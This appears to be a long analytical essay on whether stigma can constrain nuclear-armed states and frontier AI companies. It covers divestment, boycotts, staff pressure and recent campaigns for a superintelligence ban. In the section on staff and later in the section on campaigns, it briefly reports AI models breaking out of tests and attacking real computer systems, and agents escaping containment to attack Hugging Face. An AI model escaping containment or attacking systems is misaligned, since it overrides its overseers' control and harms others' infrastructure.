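A country that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons can attend the treaty's meetings as an observer without accepting any obligations. Four NATO countries, Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands, attended the first meeting in Vienna in June 2022. So did Australia, and Finland and Sweden, which had just applied to join NATO. Supporters could reasonably regard this as a success, because NATO had condemned the treaty and the United States had urged its allies to have nothing to do with it.

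But the visitors did not weaken their commitment to NATO. Germany told the meeting it could not join a treaty that conflicted with its membership of the alliance, including nuclear deterrence. The Netherlands did not return for the second meeting in late 2023, and no NATO country attended the third in March 2025. Japan sent no delegation to any of the three, although survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had pleaded with the government to go.

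The numbers are small, but they changed as one would expect if fear of Russia outweighed the stigma. The European governments that had been most willing to listen to the treaty's supporters were by then rearming, and some doubted that the United States would protect them. Attending would have required little money and hardly weakened their militaries, but even this small gesture had become politically unattractive.

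### The nuclear-armed states since 2017

On the day the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said that they did not intend "to sign, ratify or ever become party to it" and that their legal obligations would not change. In September 2017 NATO said that a ban without any nuclear-armed states would not reduce any arsenals or improve anyone's security. In October 2018 China and Russia joined the other three recognised nuclear-armed states in declaring that the treaty would not bind them and did not contribute to customary international law, the unwritten rules that apply even to states that have not signed a treaty.

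In October 2020, as the treaty approached its fiftieth ratification, the United States wrote to governments that had joined, calling their decision a "strategic error" and urging them to withdraw. Campaigners took the letter as a sign that stigma worried Washington, reasoning that a government would not lobby against a treaty that had no effect. But the United States could have worried about losing bases and political support in allied countries even if it felt no shame about its weapons. Brad Roberts, a former American defence official quoted by Sauer and Reveraert, had warned that the treaty would do "significant damage" to the American nuclear umbrella if allies joined.

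The treaty's supporters can take little encouragement from the world's nuclear arsenals. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated the world total at 14,935 warheads at the start of 2017 and 12,241 at the start of 2025. The United States and Russia together had about 3,200 fewer, mainly because they were dismantling warheads they had already retired. The other seven nuclear-armed countries added more than 400, mostly because China's arsenal grew from about 270 to about 600. Britain had planned to reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads, but in 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260.

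ICAN estimates that the nine countries also increased their spending on nuclear weapons, from $72.9 billion in 2019 to just over $100 billion in 2024. The rise was 37 per cent, or about 12 per cent after adjusting for American inflation.

These trends do not prove the treaty had no effect. The United States had planned its modernisation programme years before 2017, and China is responding mainly to American power. Arsenals might have grown faster without the ban. But nobody has identified a warhead, missile or submarine that a government gave up because of the treaty.

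The TPNW may have done more for the older norm against using nuclear weapons. In June 2022, with Russia threatening escalation over Ukraine, the treaty's members condemned "any and all nuclear threats". Five months later the G20 called such threats inadmissible, and ICAN says the earlier declaration helped lead to that statement. The order of events fits ICAN's claim, but China and India, G20 members outside the treaty, had their own reasons to oppose nuclear war in Europe.

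### Can governments argue the public out of it?

*Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), by Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons, reports a survey of 1,333 people in Japan that tested whether official arguments can weaken public support for the treaty. About 75 per cent wanted the country to join, 17.7 per cent were against and the rest were undecided. The researchers then showed some respondents policy arguments against joining and exposed others to social pressure, but neither method turned the public against the treaty.

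Americans were more open to persuasion. The same three researchers surveyed 1,219 of them for *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022). About 65 per cent supported eliminating nuclear weapons through the treaty when they heard no argument against it. Government criticism and information about what other groups thought could both shift opinion. Messages claiming that the treaty would harm security or was badly designed were the most effective, and increased opposition regardless of people's earlier views on policy.

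The experiments suggest that public stigma can fail to change government policy in different ways. In the United States, officials can reduce support for a ban by making their case, and they have far more opportunities to be heard than ICAN does. In Japan, support survived the government's arguments, but successive governments have still refused to join. Few people base their vote on the issue, and a prime minister has less reason to act on the mild preference of a large majority than on the worries of an ally or the threat from a hostile neighbour.

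A single exposure to an argument is also a poor substitute for a real campaign. If an American president seriously considered joining, opponents would repeat their case for months and supporters would answer it. The experiments cannot show which side would win such a debate.

### The dispute over the treaty

Sauer and Reveraert expected stigma to open a debate inside the democracies, with citizens, parliaments and investors pressing leaders who would not change their minds on their own. They did not expect the ban to disarm anyone automatically. Charli Carpenter makes a stronger claim in a *World Politics Review* article quoted in UMass Amherst's *Charli Carpenter Writes About the Movement Against Nuclear Weapons* (2024). She writes that treating nuclear weapons as a humanitarian scourge weakened their symbolic power and likened those who have them to war criminals. That may describe how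 the treaty's members now see the weapons, but not how the states that own them do, and by Adler-Nissen's account a state has to share a norm before it can feel ashamed of breaking it.

Sauer and Reveraert recognise this difficulty but argue that nuclear-armed states already share part of the norm, because in 2010 the five recognised ones joined in expressing "deep concern" about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear use. But that statement was about using the weapons, and a government can find nuclear war horrifying while regarding its arsenal as the best way to prevent one.

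They also predicted that Britain was the nuclear-armed state most likely to come under pressure to disarm, because it had an old peace movement, a Scottish National Party opposed to nuclear weapons, and a Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, who had said he would never use them. Britain did debate its nuclear weapons, but their supporters won. Corbyn lost the 2019 election, and Labour returned to power in 2024 promising to keep and renew the nuclear-armed submarines. In 2025 the Labour government decided to buy aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs.

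Critics object that the treaty puts pressure only on open societies, and the evidence mostly supports them. The Dutch petition, the divesting banks and the observers all came from democracies, and no comparable movement has appeared in Russia, China or North Korea. Supporters can reply that a partial effect is worth having, because democracies own about half of the world's warheads. That reply is weaker if disarmament on one side would tempt the other, as many Europeans now fear. So far the treaty has been too weak to do the harm that Roberts warned of, since no democracy has given up nuclear weapons or left a nuclear alliance because of it.

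A related complaint is that the treaty's members spare other offenders direct criticism. Their 2022 declaration condemned all nuclear threats but did not name Russia, which had made the most prominent ones that year. Members may have wanted to keep the norm universal and avoid a quarrel among themselves, and a statement that applies to everyone is harder to dismiss as Western propaganda. But stigma depends on identifying the offender, and Sauer and Reveraert themselves argue that condemning weapons without condemning their owners does not work.

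The claim that the ban (the TPNW) divides NPT members has less support. The 2015 NPT review conference failed before the ban existed, over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 because the draft referred to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied, and the dispute over Iran prevented agreement in 2026. No member has left the NPT for the ban. Members do disagree over the slow pace of disarmament, but that dispute began decades before the ban.

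Supporters also argue that the nuclear ban treaty needs more time, since it has been in force for less than six years. The landmine precedent gives this argument little support, because the export trade in mines had largely stopped by the mid-1990s, within a few years of the campaign's founding and before the Mine Ban Treaty opened for signature. ICAN has campaigned since 2007, and no nuclear-armed state has yet given up any part of its nuclear forces in response.

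## How could stigma constrain an AI company?

Campaigners against cluster munitions had more success with Textron, which stopped making them, than with the Pentagon. A company depends on employees, investors, customers and suppliers, and any of them can leave without waiting for a treaty. A few companies build the most advanced AI, so some people who want to slow its development hope to do so by stigmatizing those companies.

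### Miller's argument

In 2023, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that public anger might cut off AI companies' money and talent. Many forecasts of when companies would build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) focused on the technical difficulty and assumed that both would keep arriving. Miller expected the anger to start with familiar grievances, such as professionals losing their jobs, sexual uses of AI that disgust people, and criminals using AI to kill. He thought people would come to see AI researchers much as they see arms dealers. Graduates would then choose other careers, ethical funds would exclude AI companies, and suppliers would drop them to avoid sharing the disgrace.

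Miller thought such a backlash could slow AI more than even very strict regulation. Governments have to negotiate and enforce a treaty, whereas disgust can spread across borders without anyone's agreement, and people who feel it will report offenders. He also argued that law depends on stigma, because police and officials must believe a rule is right before they will act forcefully against determined developers. He first presented this as a forecast, without saying whether a backlash would be good, and later argued for stigmatizing the development of superintelligence.

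Readers who replied to him doubted that stigma could outweigh the benefits of AI. AI is useful in nearly every part of the economy, and each improvement earns money long before anyone builds a dangerous system. Human cloning, the nearest precedent, offered little profit. Another country might welcome the work for reasons of national security, much as some governments tolerate cybercriminals. Pornography, gambling and illegal drugs are huge industries despite moderate stigma, and one critic thought only a prohibition as universal as the one against incest would be enough.

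Stigma hasn't stopped pornography, but Miller gave a good reason why it might still constrain AI companies. A few people with a camera can make pornography for several thousand dollars, so nobody's refusal to take part would stop it, while building an advanced AI system requires scarce researchers, enormous capital and specialised chips. His answer about other countries is weaker now, because he said in 2023 that the United States was the only significant developer, and Chinese companies have since come much closer. He also pointed to behaviour genetics and intelligence research as fields that stigma had held back, but unlike AI companies, those fields depended mostly on universities and public grants and produced little that could be sold.

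Another difficulty is that people angry about lost jobs or fake pornography may target the most visible uses of AI and overlook the research that could lead to superintelligence.

### Investors and lenders

If many investors refuse to own a company's shares, the price falls until others will buy them. At the lower price, buyers expect a higher return on each dollar. The company must offer that return, called its cost of capital, whenever it raises money.

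A company that pays its owners *C* every year for ever is worth *C*/*r*, where *r* is the annual return investors require. If *C* is $1 billion and *r* is 10 per cent, the company is worth $10 billion. If stigma raises *r* to 12 per cent, the value falls by a sixth, to $8.3 billion. A new data centre that should return 11 per cent a year would be worth building before the change but not after.

The fall is larger if the income is growing. If it grows at a rate of *g* a year, the value is *C*/(*r* − *g*). For income that starts at $1 billion and grows by 5 per cent a year, the same rise in *r* cuts the value from $20 billion to $14.3 billion, or by 29 per cent. AI companies' share prices depend heavily on distant profits, so they should fall more than most when *r* rises.

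Some disreputable companies do face a penalty of about this size. In *The price of sin*, Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) compared American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies with similar firms in other industries. The "sin stocks" returned roughly 2 to 2.5 per cent a year more, and their valuations were 15 to 20 per cent lower. Pension funds, universities and other institutions sensitive to public criticism held fewer of them, but mutual funds and hedge funds did not avoid them.

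This penalty partly reflects centuries-old disapproval of drinking and gambling rather than any single campaign, and part of the extra return compensates shareholders for the risk of lawsuits. The companies adapted by borrowing more, which Hong and Kacperczyk attribute to debt markets being less public than stock markets. That makes lenders a less promising target than shareholders. The extra return also gives investors who do not mind the stigma a reason to keep buying.

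Deliberate divestment seems to have a far smaller effect. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimate that at current levels it changes a targeted company's cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. The two-point rise in the first example is about 450 times as large. A rise of 0.0044 points would bring that company's required return from 10 to 10.0044 per cent and reduce its $10 billion value by about $4.4 million.

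The effect is small because socially conscious investors hold less than 2 per cent of American stock market wealth, and other investors need little inducement to buy the shares they sell. Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that socially conscious investors would need to hold more than 80 per cent of the market to have a significant effect. They also found that share prices hardly moved when companies joined or left a leading index of socially responsible firms. A 1999 study by Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, cited by Hong and Kacperczyk, found that the shareholder boycott of apartheid South Africa had little effect on company valuations, though the companies had little business there to begin with.

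An investor who sells shares also passes their votes to someone else, probably someone less concerned. Berk and van Binsbergen therefore think that investors who want to change a company should buy its shares and vote.

AI companies have had no visible trouble raising money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It then raised a record $81.3 billion in November 2026 (CBS News (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on the first day of trading, while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Stigma did not keep buyers away, even if it raised Anthropic's cost of capital.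 Makers of nuclear weapons have also kept their access to capital despite divestment.

### Customers

A boycott of Anthropic could work with few supporters if they included big customers. The company told investors that a large part of its revenue comes through a small number of customers and distributors, including SpaceX and Microsoft, and that losing even one big customer could hurt it (Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). But SpaceX and Microsoft develop AI themselves, so they are unlikely to leave because they think developing it is wrong.

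Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a more ordinary complaint from business customers, that AI costs too much. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this the fairest criticism of AI so far.

A customer who leaves one AI company on moral grounds can usually switch to a rival with a similar product. That punishes the first company but does not slow the industry. To slow the industry, customers would have to give up AI while their competitors kept using it, and few businesses will do that for a cause.

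### Suppliers and landlords

The payment system proved to be a chokepoint for pornography. In December 2020 the *New York Times* reported that Pornhub, a large video site, hosted recordings of rape and child abuse. Within a week, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments there. Pornhub then removed the videos that unverified users had uploaded, which were most of the videos on the site. The card companies lost very little income by refusing these payments.

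British animal rights activists put much harsher pressure on Huntingdon Life Sciences, which tested drugs and chemicals on animals. From 1999 they targeted its banks, insurers and shareholders until many left, and some activists went to prison for blackmail and intimidation. The company survived because the British government was willing to support it. The Bank of England gave it an account when commercial banks would not, and the government later provided insurance.

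AI companies also depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips they use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Either could devastate an AI company by refusing to supply it, but unlike Visa and Mastercard, it would be giving up some of its best business. Governments that regard AI as essential to national security would also have more reason to step in than Britain had in Huntingdon's case.

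The communities that host data centres have been more willing to refuse. Anthropic lists their opposition as a risk to its business, and Ortutay quotes its prospectus on disputes over land, water and "limited power resources". Opposition can delay construction and raise its cost. But residents can object to a data centre without having any opinion about superintelligence, and a company can satisfy them by building elsewhere or supplying its own electricity.

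### Politicians

Stigma makes it harder for politicians to defend an industry and easier to tax or restrict it. As smoking became less respectable in the United States, governments raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking in many public places. In the late 1990s, the states won a settlement worth more than $200 billion from tobacco companies. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to less than 12 per cent by the early 2020s. Health warnings, taxes and stigma all contributed, and their effects are hard to separate. The tobacco companies raised their prices and remained profitable.

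Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident with any company's advanced AI could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" (Ortutay). Even a careful company could therefore suffer for another's mistake, which gives each company some interest in how the others behave.

Politicians can also punish a company for its restraint. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, because the company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk over the same refusal. The label is a stigma in Goffman's terms, and courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon could apply it. Anthropic told investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, according to Nolan.

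### Staff and recruits

Employees are probably in the best position to constrain an AI company. Few people know how to train the most advanced models, those people can easily find other work, and they learn of dangers before the public does.

Stigma can make staff more expensive. The economist Robert Frank asked Cornell University students to choose between writing advertisements for Camel cigarettes and for the American Cancer Society. Most preferred the charity if the pay was the same, and wanted thousands of dollars a year more to work for the cigarette brand. But AI companies can afford much larger premiums. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million.

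The best-known staff revolt was over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 Google employees, nearly 5 per cent of the workforce, signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it promised not to develop AI for weapons. The contract was tiny compared with Google's annual revenue of more than $100 billion, but some managers had hoped it would lead to much more work.

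The protest did not stop the project. Other companies, notably Palantir, took over the work. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons in February 2025. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a new letter during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. But Google's parent company has nearly 200,000 employees, so the signers were a much smaller share of the workforce than in 2018.

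Employees who fear superintelligence are asking for more than the Maven protesters did. Google could drop one small contract and carry on, but building more capable models is the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In an early count, the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google, including DeepMind (thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Asking for a policy is a much smaller sacrifice than refusing to work.

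The companies did respond a little. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly because of employees' concerns, while they investigated cases where their models had broken out of tests and attacked real computer systems. However, OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

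By November the doubts had spread within Anthropic and OpenAI. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, others wanted to stop training new models, and several feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

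These employees are afraid of what they have seen at work, which is different from being ashamed of what outsiders think of them. The report is good evidence that pressure from staff could matter, but not that stigma has begun to cause that pressure. Stigma might still help by making it easier for employees to speak up or leave.

Staff have forced an AI company to reverse a major decision at least once. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. The employees succeeded because nearly all of them acted together and had jobs waiting at Microsoft. They also had a financial interest in the company's stability. In Granovetter's model, employees worried about AI may each be waiting for more colleagues to act first. A strike by half of Anthropic's staff could stop a training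 run, whereas a strike by a tenth would only embarrass the company.

### Could stigma backfire?

Employees who worry most about what a disgraced company is doing are the most likely to leave. Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 researchers are cautious, and that stigma drives out 20 of them along with 10 of the others. If the company replaces all 30 with people who do not mind the stigma, it works as fast as before, but only 10 per cent of its researchers are cautious. If it cannot replace anyone, the cautious share still falls to about 14 per cent, but the company has lost 30 per cent of its researchers. Whether stigma slows the company therefore depends largely on how easily it can hire. Worried staff were already leaving in February 2026, some in protest, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

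Stigma can also move work to a less scrupulous company. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after the Pentagon cut its use of Claude. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said its staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as responsible.

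A company that expects condemnation may also become more secretive. Anthropic and OpenAI staff have discussed keeping their strongest models for internal use only, although for safety reasons. Outsiders would know less about such models, and as Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Rivals will admit less about risk if they see critics use a company's admissions against it.

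Some of Miller's critics also thought it was too early for moral condemnation. When a small group calls respected people evil, onlookers may decide the group is the problem. Campaigners would also be attacking AI researchers, who give warnings about AI much of their credibility. These critics preferred to blame chief executives and treat researchers as potential allies. Miller replied that most people already worry about AI but do not realise they are in the majority, so campaigners should make that known.

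The other objections also have reasonable replies. Cautious employees are useful inside a company only if they can change what it does, and those at Anthropic have not stopped it from racing. Coxon's resignation had some effect, because two senior colleagues, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed parts of his account. Every company can claim that its rivals are worse, but they cannot all be right. Secrets are harder to keep when employees disapprove of what they are hiding, as the leaks to Mills suggest.

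The danger of shifting work to a rival is greatest when campaigners single out one company, especially the one that admits most about its risks. A campaign against the whole industry would reduce that danger, but it would still need to reach companies in other countries. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI leaders increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary, but that any company slowing down alone would lose too much. Supporters of stigma therefore have a reason to seek a common rule, which would let a company slow down without losing staff and customers to a rival.

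## What have campaigns to stigmatize advanced AI achieved so far?

Most organised campaigners against advanced AI now want a rule that would bind every company. Some brief legislators and rarely denounce anyone. Others try to stigmatize the companies and their chief executives by protesting at their offices or urging customers to leave. The lobbyists have achieved more, although neither Britain nor the United States has passed the ban they want.

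### One sentence, many signatures

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, published a one-sentence statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed on a safe and controllable way to do it and the public strongly supported it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the first signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and two evangelical leaders. Beatrice Fihn, who ran ICAN when it won the Nobel Peace Prize, also signed. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year.

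The signatories meant different things by signing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelicals, called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Moore's objection could support a taboo, but Russell's would no longer apply once engineers had solved the safety problem, much as objections to editing embryos may weaken when the procedure becomes safer.

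FLI has since turned to voters. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes an $8 million advertising campaign in five American states and a declaration by left-wing, right-wing and religious groups. The declaration's demands include criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House in turn use stigma against the people giving the warnings, calling FLI's work "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China.

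### Lobbying in Britain and Canada

ControlAI, a non-profit group, presents superintelligence to legislators as a threat to national security. According to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, its staff have briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, and more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign. The group has also helped tens of thousands of people contact their representatives.

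The 125 have not all endorsed a ban. Labour MP Alex Sobel, one of them, says the group recognises superintelligence as a security threat and supports binding regulation of the most powerful AI, a milder request than a ban. On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would prohibit superintelligent systems, restrict work that leads towards them, create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a global ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

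Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, about one in twenty members of the two houses, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Former ministers can sign such a letter with little risk to their careers, so their support is weaker evidence of a shift than a serving minister's would be.

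The government refused to back the bill, saying it was not the right approach. Without government support, a backbencher's bill very rarely becomes law. But *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks, so campaigners can now ask what came of that.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders first proposed a halt to data centre construction, which his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (March 2026) presented as a pause in AI development. On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced on 23 September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban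 on superintelligence.

The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that "advanced" means trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably exceeded.

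People who broke the proposed law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. This comparison is grafting in Price's sense, since it encourages the public to treat an AI laboratory like a private nuclear weapons factory.

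Pinsent Masons thinks the bill is unlikely to progress because the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress favour AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that Casar is already planning a smaller "skinny bill" for the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and that he thinks some Republicans might support it.

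### Where the line would run

A norm against developing a technology needs a definition that people can recognise, and campaigners have proposed several. FLI defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. ControlAI's website defines it as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Sobel's bill defines it as AI that could damage British security by displacing or subverting human authorities.

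The American definition is much wider. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. A court could plausibly find that the bill bans Astra.

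Reason makes the related objection that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies already make. The bill would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors' press release says that today's models can automate research.

The bill's text does seem to have this effect, but its sponsors may not regard that as a flaw. The bill would stop the work early, as a rule against mirror ribosomes would, but many people use AI every day, while hardly anyone would miss mirror ribosomes. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Most of that objection doesn't apply to a ban on a machine that nobody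 has built, and some of it might not apply to Casar's narrower bill.

### Protest and shame

The groups that confront companies directly are much smaller. PauseAI, which wants a halt to the most dangerous development, does not allow civil resistance or direct action. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), two activists who met through PauseAI founded Stop AI to use those methods, and one of them left in August 2025 amid internal disputes. PauseAI also objects to being called "anti-AI", and in a reply published with Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, it described many of its members as techno-optimists. These members want to stigmatize a particular project, not the rest of the technology.

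In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in London. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls it the largest protest ever solely about the risks of AI. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with harms that AI already causes. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that Pull the Plug put up posters at OpenAI's London office to protest against the company's part in AI-powered warfare. It also reports that a consumer campaign called QuitGPT was attracting attention.

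Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions launched the American group Irreplaceable in August 2026. It combines shaming with lobbying, and its aim is legislation. Its website accuses technology executives of openly admitting that they are building "a doomsday machine" and of not caring as long as the money keeps coming. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out to build a mass membership in 2026, press every candidate to take a position in 2028 and have binding federal rules in place by 1 January 2030. ControlAI thinks superintelligence could arrive before 2030, in which case those rules might come too late.

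On 20 October 2026, Irreplaceable and 18 partner organisations, including a nurses' union and the Women's March, held a national walkout to "Freeze AI". KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses, and about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. One rally is a poor guide to national turnout, but OpenAI's headquarters was the most obvious target in the country. One sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", a demand a company could meet by changing its cooling system.

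Other campaigners put pressure on politicians. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) describes a letter in which the group Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation.

### Did the companies change?

In mid-September 2026, Fight for the Future's *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) announced that the heads of the major AI companies were calling for a "pause". The statements that campaigners quote are weaker. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying on 12 September that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI models. Two days later, Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", without proposing to stop. By 23 September, technology chief executives were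 urging the United Nations to act, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

The companies had made firmer promises earlier. Sanders's office points out that Anthropic said in 2023 it would pause or delay its models if they outpaced its safeguards, and that Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 they would halt development in similar circumstances. By quoting these promises, Sanders is attempting the rhetorical entrapment that Bower found in American landmine policy. AI companies should be unusually susceptible to it, because few industries have described their own product as a possible cause of human extinction.

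Rhetoric about advanced AI has so far changed more than conduct. Nobody has shown that a march or a petition contributed to the steps OpenAI and Anthropic took to pause training. The incidents that prompted those steps also helped the campaigners. In July the public learned that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and legislators introduced the British and American bills within about two months. The episode fits Finnemore and Sikkink's description of a shock that makes room for a new norm.

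### Dislike and disgrace

Americans are uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC survey published in October 2026, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want only a little more caution, and "somewhat or very concerned" covers both passing worry and dread. But the general result does not depend on one pollster's wording. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways and found more negative than positive answers in all of them.

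FLI came closest to asking about a prohibition in its own poll, released with its statement. Hardin reports that 64 per cent thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The first question is worded in a way that encourages agreement, since few people would want something built before experts think it safe. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, used the second result to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone who did not choose the status quo, whatever they wanted instead.

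None of these polls measures stigma, because people can disapprove of an industry without shunning it, thinking less of those who work there, or refusing to buy from it. Lovely (2026) observes in *Freeze AI!* that ChatGPT spread faster than any earlier consumer software. Pollsters could measure stigma better by asking people whether they would be embarrassed to work for OpenAI, or unhappy if their daughter did. Sociologists have long used such questions to measure prejudice against groups of people.

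The polls may still help to create a stigma by showing worried people that they are in the majority, as Miller wanted.

### The Nuclear Freeze as a model

Lovely, a journalist writing in *The Nation*, thinks opponents of AI should copy the Nuclear Freeze. He credits its success to a demand that was ambitious, simple enough for ordinary people to understand without knowing the details of missiles, and bilateral, so nobody could fairly call it a plan for America to disarm alone. In 1980, before there was a national movement, 59 per cent of voters in three Massachusetts districts supported a freeze, including in places that Reagan carried the same day. The coalition later included retired admirals, trade unions, advocates of a balanced budget and Catholic bishops.

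Irreplaceable gives a shorter account, in which a million people filled Central Park and then "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". It leaves out that the two governments never adopted a freeze.

Critics consider the Nuclear Freeze a bad model for AI campaigns. On 30 November 2026, the news site Semafor reported on a new campaign, modeled on the Freeze, by a group seeking to freeze AI development. The next day, Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, called people who want such a freeze the most dogmatic opponents of AI and repeated Krauthammer's verdict that the Nuclear Freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Krauthammer also complained that the Freeze would give up leverage. Applied to AI, that argument would mean that a country that stops first has nothing left to trade.

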